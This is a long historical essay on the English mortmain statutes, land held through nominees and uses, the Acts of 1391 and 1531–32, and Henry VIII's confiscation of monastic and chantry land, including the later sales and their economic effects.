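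A more serious difficulty is that a count of licences leaves out land acquired without one. Cirencester made most of its illegal acquisitions in the reign of Edward I, when licences were scarcest. Raban accepted that some evasion took place but thought there was too little to distort the picture. Jones disagreed because of what he had found at Thorney, where the monks recorded their acquisitions whether or not the king knew about them. Evidence from a few houses can't settle the matter for the whole Church, but the early scarcity of licences probably makes the fall in acquisitions look larger than it was.

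Nichols goes further and argues that the statute had little effect on the growth of church landholdings. He studied the houses of Augustinian canons (priests who lived together under a monastic rule) in and around the diocese of Worcester. They received about a hundred licences, only ten of them after 1400. Lanthony, Cirencester and the small priory of St Oswald's in Gloucester all went on adding property, mostly close to what they already had. St Augustine's in Bristol added little, but it had acquired all its major churches by 1184, so the ban does not explain why it stopped acquiring them.

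His case is weaker where he relies on income. The canons' recorded incomes rose a great deal between the tax valuation of 1291 and the Crown's survey of 1535, but as he acknowledges, the earlier valuation was far too low. The assessors put Lanthony's income at about £105 a year. Adding the parish churches they missed brings it to £199, without counting its estates in Ireland.

Nichols also estimates that Cirencester's acquisitions after 1279 brought in nearly £300 a year. He assumes that the fines equalled about one year's income from the land. If the abbey paid three years' income, which later became the usual rate for a licence, the £234 in fines would represent land worth only £78 a year, and his estimate would fall by half or more. His evidence still shows that a determined house with money could keep expanding.

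Other causes slowed the Church's acquisitions, some of them before 1279. Hundreds of religious houses opened in the twelfth century, but founders established fewer than ten new houses of monks between 1216 and 1350. Raban concluded that the statute could at most have sped up a decline in gifts that had already begun. More donors now came from families of modest means, who could spare money more easily than land.

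Wright notes that a chantry cost about five marks a year, so a well-off family could have daily prayers without founding a monastery. Thomas de Northfolk may also have had a more personal motive, since he had obtained a royal pardon in 1303 for causing his brother's death. His gift still needed a licence because the rent would pass from one chaplain to the next for ever. Chantries therefore drew property away from monasteries, but the property still passed into mortmain.

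Raban suggested that the statute may also have encouraged donors to give cash or luxury goods instead of land. Nichols doubts this because he found only a handful of such gifts among the Worcester licences. But the ban was on transfers of land, so most gifts of cash would not have needed a licence, and the Patent Rolls, which record the licences, are a poor place to look for them.

The evidence on whether monasteries were short of money is mixed. Popes and kings taxed them heavily, and many houses had promised people corrodies, which were lifelong allowances of food and lodging. Raban saw signs of financial strain even before the statute, when Crowland paid for a manor in instalments in the 1260s. Jones replies that Crowland bought numerous other properties in those years, including a second manor in 1271, and that none of the three houses he studied was short of money before 1348. Nearby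 Ramsey Abbey kept investing fairly heavily in land until 1348, though less than in the thirty years before 1285.

Prior Clement of Spalding (1294–1318) could afford to build a magnificent chapel but made few legal acquisitions. A clerk at the priory called acquisitions difficult and burdensome without explaining why. He may have been thinking of the law, but the abbots of Crowland and Thorney both made some major acquisitions between 1299 and 1304.

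The ban probably slowed the Church's acquisitions for about twenty years, though nobody can now measure by how much. After that, it mainly made them more expensive and troublesome. It explains little of the longer decline in acquisitions, because gifts had begun to fall before 1279 and the Worcester houses were seeking fewer licences by the end of the fourteenth century, long after the king had made licences easy to get.

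### Whether the king wanted the money

If the ban did not stop the Church from acquiring land, Plucknett's remark that the king took a toll on every gift looks more persuasive. The historian S. A. Standen went further, claiming that licensing was royal policy from the beginning. One entry on the Patent Rolls gives this view some support. In July 1280 Edward I acknowledged that the abbot of Robertsbridge had paid a fine of 100 marks, about £67, for entering land in the king's fee. But the clerk did not mention the statute, and Henry III had already complained about his losses on land held directly from the Crown, so the fine may have been unrelated to the new ban.

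Raban found little reason to believe that Edward issued the statute to raise money, and most of the evidence supports her. In the Worcester diocese, Nichols found no recorded fine for any licence that the canons obtained in the thirteenth century. If Edward had banned transfers in order to sell exemptions, he would presumably have sold more of them in the first twenty years.

The Crown later turned the ban into revenue, though not very consistently. Raban found heavy fines in times of crisis, such as the last years of Edward I's reign and 1311–12. By the sixteenth century, the usual charge for a licence was about three years' income from the land. Land sold for about twenty years' income, so the licence added roughly 15 per cent to the price.

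General licences fit the revenue theory less well. Of the 781 that Raban counted between 1309 and 1377, only 33 carried a fine, although Nichols, following Raban, connects their introduction with Edward II's shortage of money. Some recipients may have paid in ways the clerks did not record, and a king could also use licences to repay favours. Richard II, for example, allowed Lanthony to take over three vicarages after it lent him 100 marks. Even when a king charged nothing, he learned what a house was acquiring and set a limit on it.

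When the donor held his land directly from the king, the later fine of three years' income reasonably compensated the king for what he lost. In the earlier example of an estate worth £20 a year, the lord lost a little over £2 a year. The fine would be £60, enough to buy land worth £3 a year. But the king could also charge a fine when the donor held from a baron, even though the baron was the one who lost the reliefs and wardships. The baron received none of the fine, only whatever he could get for his consent.

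## Land held through nominees, and the Act of 1391

The monks of Thorney sometimes bought land in the names of nominees. English landowners turned the same idea into a lasting arrangement called the use, in which several trusted people held the legal title to land for someone else's benefit. The word comes from the Latin *ad opus*, meaning "on behalf of", which became *oes* in Old French. English speakers later confused *oes* with the ordinary word "use".

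Most people who set up uses wanted to provide for their families. A fourteenth-century landowner could leave his goods by will but not his land, and Maitland's *Trust and Corporation* (1904) traces uses to this restriction. A man who wanted to provide for his younger children, or to pay for prayers, could transfer his land to friends, keep the benefit of it while he lived, and tell them what to do with it after his death. John of Gaunt, a son of Edward III, did this with many of his estates. In February 1399 he left instructions for the friends and servants who held them, setting aside money for the good of his soul and land for his younger children.

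A religious house could benefit from the same arrangement, and it did not need a will or a death to do so.

### Income without ownership

Suppose in 1350 a knight holds a farm worth £20 a year from a baron and wants to give it to a priory without a licence. He transfers it to five neighbours as joint owners and asks them to pay the rents to the priory. The neighbours are now the legal owners, so they let the farm to tenants and owe the baron the service due for it. The priory receives the £20 a year without owning the farm.

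Edward I's statute of 1279 covered any "craft" or "wile" that brought land into mortmain, and those words seem broad enough to cover what the knight did. But the judges did not consider the farm to be in mortmain, because its owners were five laymen who would all die. The common law courts considered only who held title, not who received the money.

They were still refusing to do so in 1464, in a case printed in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Equity*. A man had occupied land that someone else held to his use, and the legal owner sued him for cutting the trees and spoiling the grass. The occupier's lawyer argued that the land was really his client's. Moyle, one of the judges, answered that this would be a good defence in Chancery but not in his court, where the land belonged to the person who held the title. A lord who wanted to seize the knight's farm would have had to persuade such judges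 that the priory had acquired land it did not own. Thomas Audley, later Henry VIII's chancellor, said in a 1526 lecture that uses had cheated lords of land in mortmain until Parliament acted in 1391.

Joint ownership also prevented the baron from collecting anything when one of the neighbours died. The dead man's share went to the other owners and not to his heir, so nobody owed relief and there was no wardship. Before the group became too small, the survivors could add members by transferring the land to someone who immediately transferred it back to them and the new members jointly.

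| Year | Event | Legal owners afterwards | Baron receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1350 | The knight transfers the farm to five neighbours | Five | nothing |
| 1358 | One neighbour dies | Four | nothing |
| 1369 | Two more die | Two | nothing |
| 1370 | The survivors transfer the farm to a lawyer, who transfers it back to them and four younger men | Six | nothing |

If the owners repeated the last step every twenty years or so, the baron would lose as much as he would have to an abbey. But the group needed more attention than an abbey did. If everyone neglected it until only one man was left, that man's death would bring the baron a relief or a wardship, or the farm itself if the man had no heir. For some time lawyers also doubted whether a last survivor's heir had to honour the arrangement.

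Lords had one remedy, the Statute of Marlborough of 1267, which let them recover a wardship if a tenant had given his land away as a trick to deprive them of it. In 1371 a knight named T. de St Edmunds used it to claim wardship of a dead tenant's son and manor. The tenant had transferred the manor to J. and others, and the knight argued that they had secretly agreed to hand it to the boy when he came of age. The court allowed him to make the argument. But the remedy required a child heir waiting for the land, so lords could not use it when the land was held for a priory.

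### The Franciscans' houses

The use was much older than the statute of 1279. Nine Franciscan friars landed at Dover in September 1224. Their rule forbade them to own anything, but they needed housing, and well-wishers soon offered it. In Oxford, Richard the Miller gave a plot to the townspeople to hold for the friars' benefit. Donors made similar arrangements in London and Canterbury, according to *Theories of origin as to the progenitor of the trust* (Zartaloudis, 2012), which follows a chronicle that a friar finished in about 1259.

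Maitland thought the Franciscans were the first in England to employ the use on a large scale. Zartaloudis thinks the friars adopted the practice rather than invented it, because people in England were already holding property on one another's behalf before they came. He also warns that the early evidence is thin and that historians have often claimed too much for it.

The friars wanted to avoid ownership itself. They cannot have been evading the ban, which was still fifty-five years away. It suited them that the law gave them no rights in their houses, since a right they could enforce in court would have looked very much like property. Because their nominee was a town, they did not have to keep replacing it, and the Oxford plot had both an owner and a beneficiary that would not die.

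After 1279, some donors to the Franciscans obtained licences rather than assume that the ban did not apply to them. Thomas le Barbur obtained one in 1280 to sell a house for the London friars' benefit. The Victoria County History's *The Franciscan friars of Maidstone* (1926) records that John atte Water obtained another in 1331 to give two houses and six acres at Maidstone to the friars themselves, although the friary was never founded.

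Some churchmen thought the friars' poverty was a pretence. The popes had claimed ownership of whatever the friars used until John XXII gave up the claim. Richard FitzRalph, Archbishop of Armagh, argued in the 1350s that the friars had been right to give up property but had betrayed their vow by accepting the fiction of papal ownership. His objection was religious, but a baron who had lost his wardships to a group of nominees could have made a similar one on financial grounds.

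### How Chancery came to enforce uses

Beneficiaries depended on the honesty of the legal owners. Thomas Messynden, a young man from Lincolnshire, found this out in about 1420. His father had transferred land worth £10 a year to four men, two of them parsons, who were to pass it on to Thomas when he was eighteen. When he asked for it, they said they would keep it. Thomas could not recover it at common law, so he petitioned the chancellor for help "for God and as a work of charity".

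The chancellor, the king's chief minister and usually a bishop, heard petitions from people who could not get justice in the ordinary courts. He could summon a legal owner by a subpoena, an order to appear or pay a penalty, and make him do what conscience required. In a 1467 case, a lawyer asked him to keep one such owner in prison until he made good the loss. The chancellor gave orders only to the person who held the title and left the title itself where it was.

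By 1471 lawyers accepted that a buyer who knew about the use also had to honour it, because in conscience he was buying someone else's land. Chancery later extended the rule to buyers who would have found out about the use if they had made proper enquiries. A buyer who paid for the land and had no reason to suspect a use could keep the land for himself.

Maitland gives two reasons why the common law judges did not do this work themselves. The land law had become too rigid to take in a new kind of ownership, and an open argument about uses would have been awkward for everybody. The great landowners wanted to leave their own land by will, but as lords they lost money when their tenants did the same. The king could only lose money, since he was always a lord and never a tenant. Leading lawyers were also deeply involved in the practice. William Gascoigne, later Chief Justice, was one of John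 of Gaunt's nominees. Thomas Littleton hardly mentioned uses in his book on land law, but relied on them in his own will.

Oddly, the chancellor, the king's own minister, protected an arrangement that cost the king money. Maitland guesses that some chancellor, faced with a scandalous case of dishonesty, acted without working out the consequences.

Maitland dates the first requests for the chancellor's help to between 1396 and 1403. According to the 1842 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, however, the clergy invented uses to get round the mortmain laws, and clerical chancellors enforced them until Parliament stopped the practice in 1391. If Maitland's dates are right, Chancery's help came only after the Act. A priory in the 1380s would have had to rely on its nominees' honesty or perhaps on the church courts, whose cases Zartaloudis thinks historians should take into account. This may be why donors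 chose their nominees so carefully.

### The Act of 1391

Parliament dealt with two evasions of mortmain law in 1391. In the first, some clergy had taken over land next to their churches with the tenants' agreement, consecrated it under papal bulls and begun burying parishioners there, which would have made most lords reluctant to seize it.

The second was the use. The main clause, as translated in *Richard II*, a collection of that king's statutes, covered people who held land to the use of "men of religion or of other spiritual persons". They had until the next Michaelmas, 29 September 1392, to obtain a licence from the king and the lords of the land, or to sell the land and put it to some other use. Otherwise they forfeited it under the rules of 1279, as though the religious house had bought it directly. The same penalty applied to any new arrangement of this kind.

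After the Act, land counted as being in mortmain if a religious house took the profits, whoever held the legal title. In the earlier example, the knight's neighbours would have had to get a licence for the priory or stop paying it the profits.

The deadline made the Act fairly gentle, since nobody lost land at once and a religious house that could afford a licence could keep the land its nominees held for it. The king stood to gain from the fees. The lords gained too, because the Act required their consent as well as the king's, whereas under the statute of 1279 their consent had not made a transfer lawful.

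Family uses also deprived lords of wardships and reliefs, but Parliament did little about them until 1490, almost a century after it had acted against uses for beneficiaries that would never die. Lords then gained a partial remedy. If someone had the use of land held by knight's service and died without making a will of it, the lord could claim the wardship of a child heir or a relief from an adult one.

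### Guilds and towns

The Act also covered land bought for guilds and fraternities, and for the "Mayors, Bailiffs and Commons" of towns that had "a perpetual commonalty", as quoted in Catholic Answers. This is the clearest sign that the objection was to owners that never died, whether or not they belonged to the Church.

Guilds are weaker evidence for this than towns, because many of them paid for masses for their dead members and could be considered religious bodies. A town was plainly a lay body. It did not hold its property in return for prayers, and canon law did not stop it from selling. But like an abbey, it continued as its members came and went, and Parliament singled out this feature. Some towns had obtained mortmain licences before 1391, so the Act may have settled a doubt more than it imposed a new burden.

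Parliament still objected to such owners for a feudal reason. A lord lost the same reliefs, wardships and escheats whether a tenant gave his land to a town or to a monastery. The economic complaint about perpetual ownership came later. Catholic Answers cites the eighteenth-century writer Daines Barrington, who thought that kings and barons before Henry VIII minded losing the profits but had no idea that the public might suffer if land stopped changing hands.

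### What happened after the deadline

It is hard to tell how many people obeyed, because houses that obtained a licence appear on the Patent Rolls but those that kept quiet about their nominees left no public record. In 1484 Parliament was still complaining about "secret and unknown feoffments" (a feoffment was a formal transfer of land), although its main worry was that buyers and others could not be sure of their rights.

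The timing of some licences suggests that the deadline had an effect. Of the three fenland houses that Jones studied, Spalding finally reached the limits of its general licences in 1391, Thorney in 1392 and Crowland in 1398, as we would expect if the monks were declaring land that nominees had been holding for them. But three houses are a small sample, and Spalding may have reached its limits before Parliament met in November 1391.

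Audley's lecture of 1526 also suggests that the Act worked. He disliked uses and said they were still depriving lords of escheats and widows of their share of their husbands' land, and leaving nobody certain of a title. Yet he treated the mortmain problem as solved by the Act. He was speaking 135 years later and may have been describing the law rather than what happened in practice, but he had good reason to mention continuing evasion if he knew of any.

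The Worcester canons obtained few licences after 1400, which could mean that they had nearly stopped acquiring land or that they had stopped applying for licences. Royal officials still caught some offenders, including Kenilworth Priory, which lost the manor of Wolston as a result.

The Act probably stopped most religious houses from relying openly on nominees. But its test was which body received the profits, so a donor could avoid it by setting up an endowment whose profits went to no corporation.

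### Prayers for twenty years

A donor could transfer land to a group of neighbours and ask them to spend the income on a priest to pray for his soul. Parishioners could together do the same for their church. In either case the land might support the same purpose for centuries without an abbey, town or other corporation having any claim to it.

In the session of 1531–32, Parliament passed an Act covering land held to the use of parish churches, chapels, guilds and similar groups, including those formed "by common assent" without incorporation. The Act also covered endowments for a perpetual obit (a yearly service for a dead person) or for a priest to serve for ever. It mentioned terms of sixty and eighty years as well, evidently because some donors had tried to avoid the words "for ever". Parliament declared that all these arrangements did the same harm as a transfer into mortmain, and made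 future ones void if they lasted more than twenty years. It exempted towns whose customs already allowed people to leave land in mortmain by will.

Land priced at twenty times its annual income yields 5 per cent a year. At that rate, the first twenty years of income make up about 62 per cent of the land's value. A donor could therefore still spend that share of a field's value on prayers before the field returned to his heirs.

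The statutes of 1279 and 1391 targeted owners and beneficiaries that never died, while the Act of 1531–32 targeted instructions that outlived the person who gave them. Under the earlier statutes, a forbidden gift to an abbey remained valid unless a lord or the king seized the land. An endowment that broke the 1531–32 Act was void from the start, so the donor's family had a direct interest in enforcing the Act.

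Sir Edward Coke, the leading lawyer two generations later, explained the Act as an attack on superstition, especially on prayers for souls in purgatory. He was probably reading later events back into it, such as the Crown's takeover of the chantries within sixteen years of the Act. Parliament's stated objection was to the length of the prayers. It still allowed anyone to pay for twenty years of such prayers, which would be a strange concession if it thought them worthless.

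### The Statute of Uses and the modern trust

Henry VIII's larger concern was the revenue he was losing through family uses. His chance came when Lord Dacre of the South died in 1533. Nominees held most of Dacre's land, and he had left instructions for them in his will. Local juries found that he had made the will to cheat the king of a wardship. The judges could not agree whether anyone could leave the use of land by will. One of them, Port, thought that a landowner could, but spoke so softly that Audley and Thomas Cromwell, the king's secretary, counted him on their side. Henry told the judges to agree, and added that those who thought the will void would have his best thanks. The judges who had not held that view then gave way.

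This put many family settlements at risk, and in 1536 Parliament passed the Statute of Uses, which gave legal title to whoever had the use of land. If Adam transferred a farm to Bernard to the use of Clare, the title passed straight through Bernard to Clare, and when she died the lord could collect whatever was due. The statute also applied to corporations, so if Adam had named a town instead of Clare, the town would have become the legal owner and the ordinary mortmain rules would have applied.

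According to Holdsworth's *A History of English Law* (1924), the statute of 1536 did not apply to leases for a term of years, to movable goods, or where the nominees had active duties to carry out. The knight's five neighbours had to let the farm, collect the rents and pay them to the priory, so they would have kept their title even after 1536. In cases like theirs, the lord's protection came from the Act of 1391.

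Lawyers also tried adding a second use to the first. Jane Tyrrel sold her land to her son for £400, on terms that he would hold it to her use for life. In *Tyrrel's Case*, in the 1550s, the judges held that these terms were void. Because the son had paid for the land, the law already gave him the use of it, and a further use for his mother contradicted the first. Holdsworth points out that the case came before the Court of Wards, where the king's financial interests mattered most. If the judges had upheld second uses, landowners could again have escaped the feudal incidents.

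Chancery refused for the same reason to enforce second uses for about a century. It began enforcing them only when the feudal incidents had disappeared and the Crown had no more revenue to lose. Lawyers called these second uses trusts. A donor could now give legal title to one person and the benefit to another by adding a few words to the deed.

The modern trust kept the main features of the medieval use and added some protections. The trustees' creditors cannot take the property, and the trustees can sell land and buy shares without ending the trust. Maitland notes that charities still appointed several trustees at once, so that many years could pass before anyone had to draw up new documents. Some lawyers had once argued that a corporation could not be made to honour a trust, because it had no conscience for Chancery to work on. Later judges ignored the argument, and by 1904 corporations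 commonly served as trustees, which avoided the need to replace trustees who died.

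## The confiscation of monastic and chantry land, 1536 to 1547

From 1279 the mortmain laws limited the land religious houses could acquire but did not affect land they already held. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII took the land of every monastery in England and Wales, and an Act of 1547 gave his son Edward VI the endowments of the chantries, in both cases without using the mortmain statutes.

Smaller closures had set a precedent. Heldring and colleagues mention the alien priories, English dependencies of French monasteries, which earlier kings closed during the wars with France. In the 1520s Cardinal Wolsey, then Henry's chief minister, closed about twenty monasteries to pay for an Oxford college and a school at Ipswich.

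Historians disagree about Henry's motives, and Peyton thinks several reinforced one another. Henry had spent his father's savings on war and had already imposed unpopular taxes. Religious reformers objected to monks because so much of their work was praying for souls in purgatory. Monks had also been among the leading critics of the king's divorce. Money cannot be the whole explanation, since Henry also closed the friaries, which had almost no land to take.

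### The survey of 1535

In 1534 Parliament recognised Henry as head of the English Church and gave him the taxes the clergy had been paying to the pope. To collect them he needed to know what every church and monastery earned, so in 1535 he sent out commissioners, whose returns make up the Valor Ecclesiasticus. The National Archives' *Snapshot of Tudor England in Henry VIII’s ‘Domesday’* reports that they counted 8,000 parish churches, 650 monasteries and 22 cathedrals, along with orchards, market stalls and open-cast coal mines. The usual total for religious houses is 825. The figure of 650 probably leaves out the nearly 190 friaries.

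Savine thought that the survey tended to undervalue property. Monks had good reason to report low incomes to a tax collector, just as they had wanted low valuations when they held general licences to acquire land. Parliament closed the houses with low incomes in 1536, so an abbot who had understated his income to save a little tax may have made his own house liable to closure.

Royal visitors also recorded the offences, real or imagined, of England's roughly 12,000 monks and nuns, and ministers laid the record before Parliament. The financial survey was more useful for the confiscation because it showed Henry what each abbey owned, where the property was and how much income it produced. Edward I had depended on lords to notice what an abbey was buying.

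### The Act of 1536

Early in 1536 Parliament passed the first Act, which gave the king every house of monks, canons or nuns with an income from property of no more than £200 a year. The history website The Anne Boleyn Files prints an abridged text. The preamble accused houses with fewer than twelve members of "vicious, carnal, and abominable living", but the legal test was income, not conduct or numbers. Parliament thanked God that religion was "right well kept" in the great monasteries and proposed to send the offending monks there to reform. The £200 limit had no obvious connection with conduct, but it was easy to apply because the commissioners had just recorded everyone's income.

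The king took each estate as the abbot had held it, with its rents and tenants. Some heads of houses had expected this and had begun to sell or lease their land, so the Act cancelled any "crafty and fraudulent" grant from the previous year. It entitled the heads to pensions for life. Ordinary monks could move to a larger house or leave with some charitable support.

Anyone who acquired a monastery's site from the king had to keep a household there and plough as much land as the monks had. The penalty was £6 13s. 4d. a month, or £80 a year, which was severe for an estate that had brought in less than £200. Parliament evidently expected the neighbours to miss the monks' hospitality and the farm work they had provided.

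Henry could exempt any house he liked. About 400 houses fell below the limit, and roughly 40 per cent of them obtained permission to stay open, some by paying a fine. The Crown was again selling exceptions to a ban, although these lasted only a few years.

### The Pilgrimage of Grace

The closures helped provoke the largest rebellion of the Tudor period. In October 1536 a crowd at Louth in Lincolnshire drove off the king's commissioners. The Lincolnshire rising soon collapsed, but the revolt spread across the Humber into Yorkshire and the north-west, where tens of thousands of people took up arms under a banner of the Five Wounds of Christ. They called their march the Pilgrimage of Grace. Their demands included the return of the smaller monasteries, an end to new taxes and the repeal of the Statute of Uses, passed earlier that year. The king's army at Doncaster was far too small to fight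 them, so his representatives promised a pardon and a fair hearing. The rebels went home, and the Crown arrested and executed many of their leaders.

Historians still disagree about why the northern rebels of 1536 rose. Richard Hoyle stresses taxes and rumours that the king would seize parish churches' goods, while Michael Bush stresses the economic effects of closing the monasteries. Peyton tested the tax and monastic explanations on about 1,000 northern parishes. He mapped monastic income from the Valor Ecclesiasticus, recorded where rebels had assembled, and estimated when each parish would have heard the news from Louth, assuming it travelled 50 kilometres a day by road and 80 by sea.

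Parishes with more monastic land were more likely to rise, and they rose sooner. A parish with twice as much monastic land as another had about a 10 per cent higher risk of rising at any given moment. Heavier taxation in the 1520s did not reliably predict a rising. Peyton's estimates imply that doubling monastic land raised the probability of a rising by less than one percentage point. He also describes the effect as roughly nine points, but that cannot be right, because rebels assembled in only fifty or so places across the North.

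He then separated the land at a monastery's own site, which hired labourers usually farmed, from its land elsewhere, which the monks usually let to tenants. A rising was more likely with more land elsewhere and less likely with more land at the site, which suggests that tenants mattered more than labourers.

Tenants had reason to fear a change of landlord. Monasteries rarely changed their terms, and did so slowly. Prices were rising in the 1530s, and a new owner might demand a larger entry fine, the lump sum due when a tenancy passed to an heir. Monks also bought their tenants' grain and spent money locally, and northerners worried that rents paid to the king would drain the region of coin. A landlord that never died therefore suited many tenants, although lords had complained about such owners since the thirteenth century.

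The statistical evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Neighbouring parishes tend to behave alike, which can produce a convincing pattern by chance. When Peyton replaced the real risings with random ones that clustered in a similar way, monastic land was even more strongly linked to the random risings in 13.6 per cent of his trials. The survey returns for most of Northumberland and parts of Yorkshire are also missing. Some rebels also had grievances against the monasteries. In the Lake Counties, some demanded to pay lower tithes to monasteries that were helping to raise the revolt.

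### Surrenders and pensions

The rebellion may have hastened the end of the larger monasteries, because some monks had encouraged it. Henry had no Act that allowed him to take these houses, so his commissioners pressed each community to surrender. The abbot and monks put their common seal to a deed granting the king everything they had.

In law, the abbey was giving its land to the Crown with the monks' consent. The rules that had kept land in the Church for centuries depended on someone remaining to enforce them, and there would be no later abbot to challenge the gift.

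Few communities felt free to refuse. The king's officials harassed reluctant houses with repeated demands for money, and the Crown executed the abbots of Jervaulx in 1537 and Glastonbury in 1539. When the Crown executed an abbot for treason, Henry also took the abbey's land. An abbey could not commit a crime, so he treated its land as the abbot's own.

In 1539 Parliament passed the *Act for the Dissolution of the Greater Monasteries*, which confirmed the king's title to the houses he already had and to any that came to him later. Without the Act, the founders' descendants might have claimed the land, because many lawyers thought that land went back to the donor's heirs when a corporation ceased to exist. Ramsey Abbey's text of the Act describes the monks as surrendering their houses of their "own free and voluntary minds", without compulsion. The last house, Waltham Abbey in Essex, surrendered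 in March 1540.

Pensions made surrender easier to accept. Monks in the larger houses commonly received £5 or £6 a year for life, about as much as a poor parish priest earned. Nuns often got less than £3, heads of the richest abbeys got £100 or more, and most friars got no pension at all. A monk who held out risked losing his pension and possibly being executed. Each pension stopped when its holder died, so the Crown made only temporary payments for land that the monasteries could have held indefinitely.

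Other people who had depended on the monasteries had weaker claims. Savine calculated that servants outnumbered monks and nuns by about three to one. Estimates of the share of monastic income that went to the poor range from 2.5 to 7 per cent. The lower figure counts only the permanent gifts recorded in the survey.

### The Chantries Acts of 1545 and 1547

In 1545 Parliament allowed Henry to take over chantries, hospitals and colleges of priests during his lifetime. It cited the cost of his wars with France and Scotland, and complained that founders' families and others were already taking the endowments for themselves. Henry's powers under the Act ended when he died in January 1547, with most of the chantries still in place.

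Edward VI's first Parliament passed a wider Act that December, condemning the belief that masses could help souls out of purgatory and promising to put the money towards schools, universities and the poor. The Crown took over the land from Easter 1548.

An abbey was a permanent body that owned its land, so Henry VIII had to dissolve the owner to close it. Many chantries had no such owner, and a group of neighbours held the land and paid a priest. The Act of 1547 took this land whoever held the title, because it applied according to what the income was for. Parliament had limited new endowments for prayers to twenty years in 1531–32 but left existing ones alone, and the 1547 Act ended those as well.

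A trade guild that paid for yearly masses therefore kept its legal existence and the rest of its property, and the Crown took only the income set aside for the masses. Towns had also been using the lands of religious guilds for their own purposes. The members of Parliament for Lynn and Coventry opposed the bill until the government promised to return this land to their towns.

Chantry priests received pensions, as the monks had. If a priest had also taught at a school, the Crown usually kept the school open and paid the teacher a fixed salary. The Crown founded few new schools and sold much of the land to pay for another war with Scotland.

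### Who ended up with the land

Henry had intended to keep the monastic estates, and he set up a department, the Court of Augmentations, to run them. If he had kept them, the land would have passed from many perpetual owners to a single one, the Crown. But war with France and Scotland between 1542 and 1547 cost about £2 million. According to Peyton, monastic property yielded about £130,000 a year from 1536 until Henry's death, including the proceeds of sales. That more than doubled his revenue but did not cover the war.

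Sales brought in £812,000 by the end of Henry's reign and another £314,000 under Edward. Estimates of how much of the confiscated land the Crown had disposed of by 1547 range from half to two-thirds. The receipts fit the lower figure better. At the usual price of twenty years' income, £812,000 would have bought land worth £40,600 a year, or about 31 per cent of the confiscated estates' annual income of £132,000. Peyton, citing a study of Devon, says that Henry gave away another 16 per cent, which brings the total to 47 per cent. This is a rough check, because the Crown did not sell everything at the usual price.

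The price of land hardly fell, even with so much for sale. Peyton calculates that if the monasteries had owned a tenth of English farmland, these sales alone would have transferred about 0.5 per cent of all English farmland a year, the same share that changed hands in the whole United Kingdom in 2024.

Most of the buyers were gentry, the landowners ranking just below the nobility. Others were courtiers or the monks' former bailiffs and stewards, who knew what the estates were worth. Tenants could seldom compete, because a manor worth £20 a year cost £400, and in Devon's tax records for 1524 half of the assessed households had £3 or less in goods, wages or income from land.

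The Hesketh family of Lancashire benefited from the confiscation. They had leased land from Chester Abbey, and after it closed they leased the same land from the king. In 1561 Thomas Hesketh bought a manor that had belonged to a religious order, and by the mid-1600s the family was opening a coal mine with several partners.

The Crown usually required buyers of monastic estates to hold them directly from the king by knight's service. Their heirs therefore owed relief or fell into wardship, and in 1540 Henry set up a Court of Wards to collect what was due. For the first time in centuries, a holder's death brought in money from these estates, but it went to the king rather than to the descendants of the barons who had complained of losing such payments.

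### Whether the economy changed

Tawney thought the sales put monastic land into the hands of enterprising gentry who farmed for profit. Heldring and colleagues tested this idea and extended it to industry. They argue that monastic land was worth more to an improving owner because fewer of its tenants held by perpetual copyhold, an inheritable tenancy at a permanently fixed rent. A landlord could gain little from improving land held this way, and a tenant who left lost whatever he had spent on it. Perpetual copyholds made up 13 per cent of a sample of 2,136 agreements on monastic estates, compared with about a third of land generally.

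The study divided England into some 15,000 parishes and classed a parish as monastic if a monastery had owned a manor there in 1535. About a third of parishes met this definition. The study compared monastic parishes with others in the same county, adjusting for area and for taxable wealth in 1525. Where medieval records allowed, it also compared how much each group had changed since before the Dissolution.

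| Outcome | Average parish | Monastic parishes compared with others in the county | Change in monastic parishes relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident gentry, 1700 | About 0.7 | 0.2 more | 35 per cent more likely to house gentry |
| Men working in agriculture, 1831 | 62 per cent | 3 points lower | 15 per cent lower |
| Men working in trade and handicraft, 1831 | About 18 per cent | 2 points higher | 13 per cent higher |
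| At least one textile mill, 1838 | 4 per cent | 1 point higher | 1 point higher |

The estimates of change since the Middle Ages are larger but less secure. The earlier employment figures come from the 1381 poll tax, so 450 years of other events separate the two observations. The earlier gentry figures come from records of which knights owned manors. A manor could not belong to an abbey and a knight at once, so some increase in gentry was inevitable once the abbeys lost their land. The simpler comparison within counties avoids both problems and still shows more gentry and less farming in monastic parishes, though the difference in farming is small.

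Peyton looked for similar effects in Devon and found very little. Across 340 parishes, a ten-point increase in the monastic share of local wealth was associated with 0.9 points more employment outside farming and industry, probably in commerce, the professions and domestic service. He found no clear effect on industry. When he grouped the parishes into 31 hundreds, the districts between parish and county, the first effect disappeared. Parishes with more buyers' surnames did not develop differently either, which counts against the idea that gentry buyers transformed the economy.

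The two studies' results may be closer than their conclusions suggest. Peyton's estimate for agriculture implies that a parish with a fifth of its wealth in monastic land would have had about 3 points less farm employment, the same as the national difference. He has too few parishes to distinguish this from zero. He has even fewer districts, only 31, so he may have found no effect there because there was none or because he had too little data.

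Gains in one parish may also have come at the expense of its neighbours. If a gentleman built a country house on an old abbey site and hired servants from nearby villages, farming's share of employment would fall in that parish but the district would be no more productive. Heldring and colleagues compare neighbouring parishes, so they could mistake this movement of workers for growth. Devon may also be unusual. Its main industry was wool, which had declined by the 1830s, while the new textile mills were mostly in the North.

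There is better evidence that the buyers' families did well. Peyton took the surnames of people who had bought monastic land in Devon and matched each with four surnames of similar wealth and frequency in the 1524 tax records. He followed both groups through later tax records to the land surveys of the 1830s and 1840s. In 1524 both groups stood at about the 76th percentile for total family wealth. By about 1840 the buyers' group had risen above the 82nd percentile and the matched group had fallen below the 72nd.

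Part of the gap comes from his counting surnames that had died out as having no wealth. Without those surnames, one of his two methods shows the advantage largely gone by the nineteenth century, while the other shows little change. The last survey also measured only land, which favours families that had bought some. The buyers may also have had talents or connections that tax records do not show. Still, they bought at a good time, since on the figures Peyton cites, land rents rose more than fourfold over the next three centuries, even after allowing for inflation.

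### Mary I and the mortmain laws

Mary I, a Catholic, became queen in 1553 and set about reuniting England with Rome. Parliament would not agree until the pope's representative, Cardinal Pole, accepted that the buyers of the confiscated land could keep it. By then the land had thousands of owners, many of whom sat in Parliament.

The Act that restored the pope's authority in the winter of 1554–55 confirmed the buyers' titles to the confiscated land. It also suspended the mortmain statutes for twenty years, so that donors could give new land to the Church without a licence.

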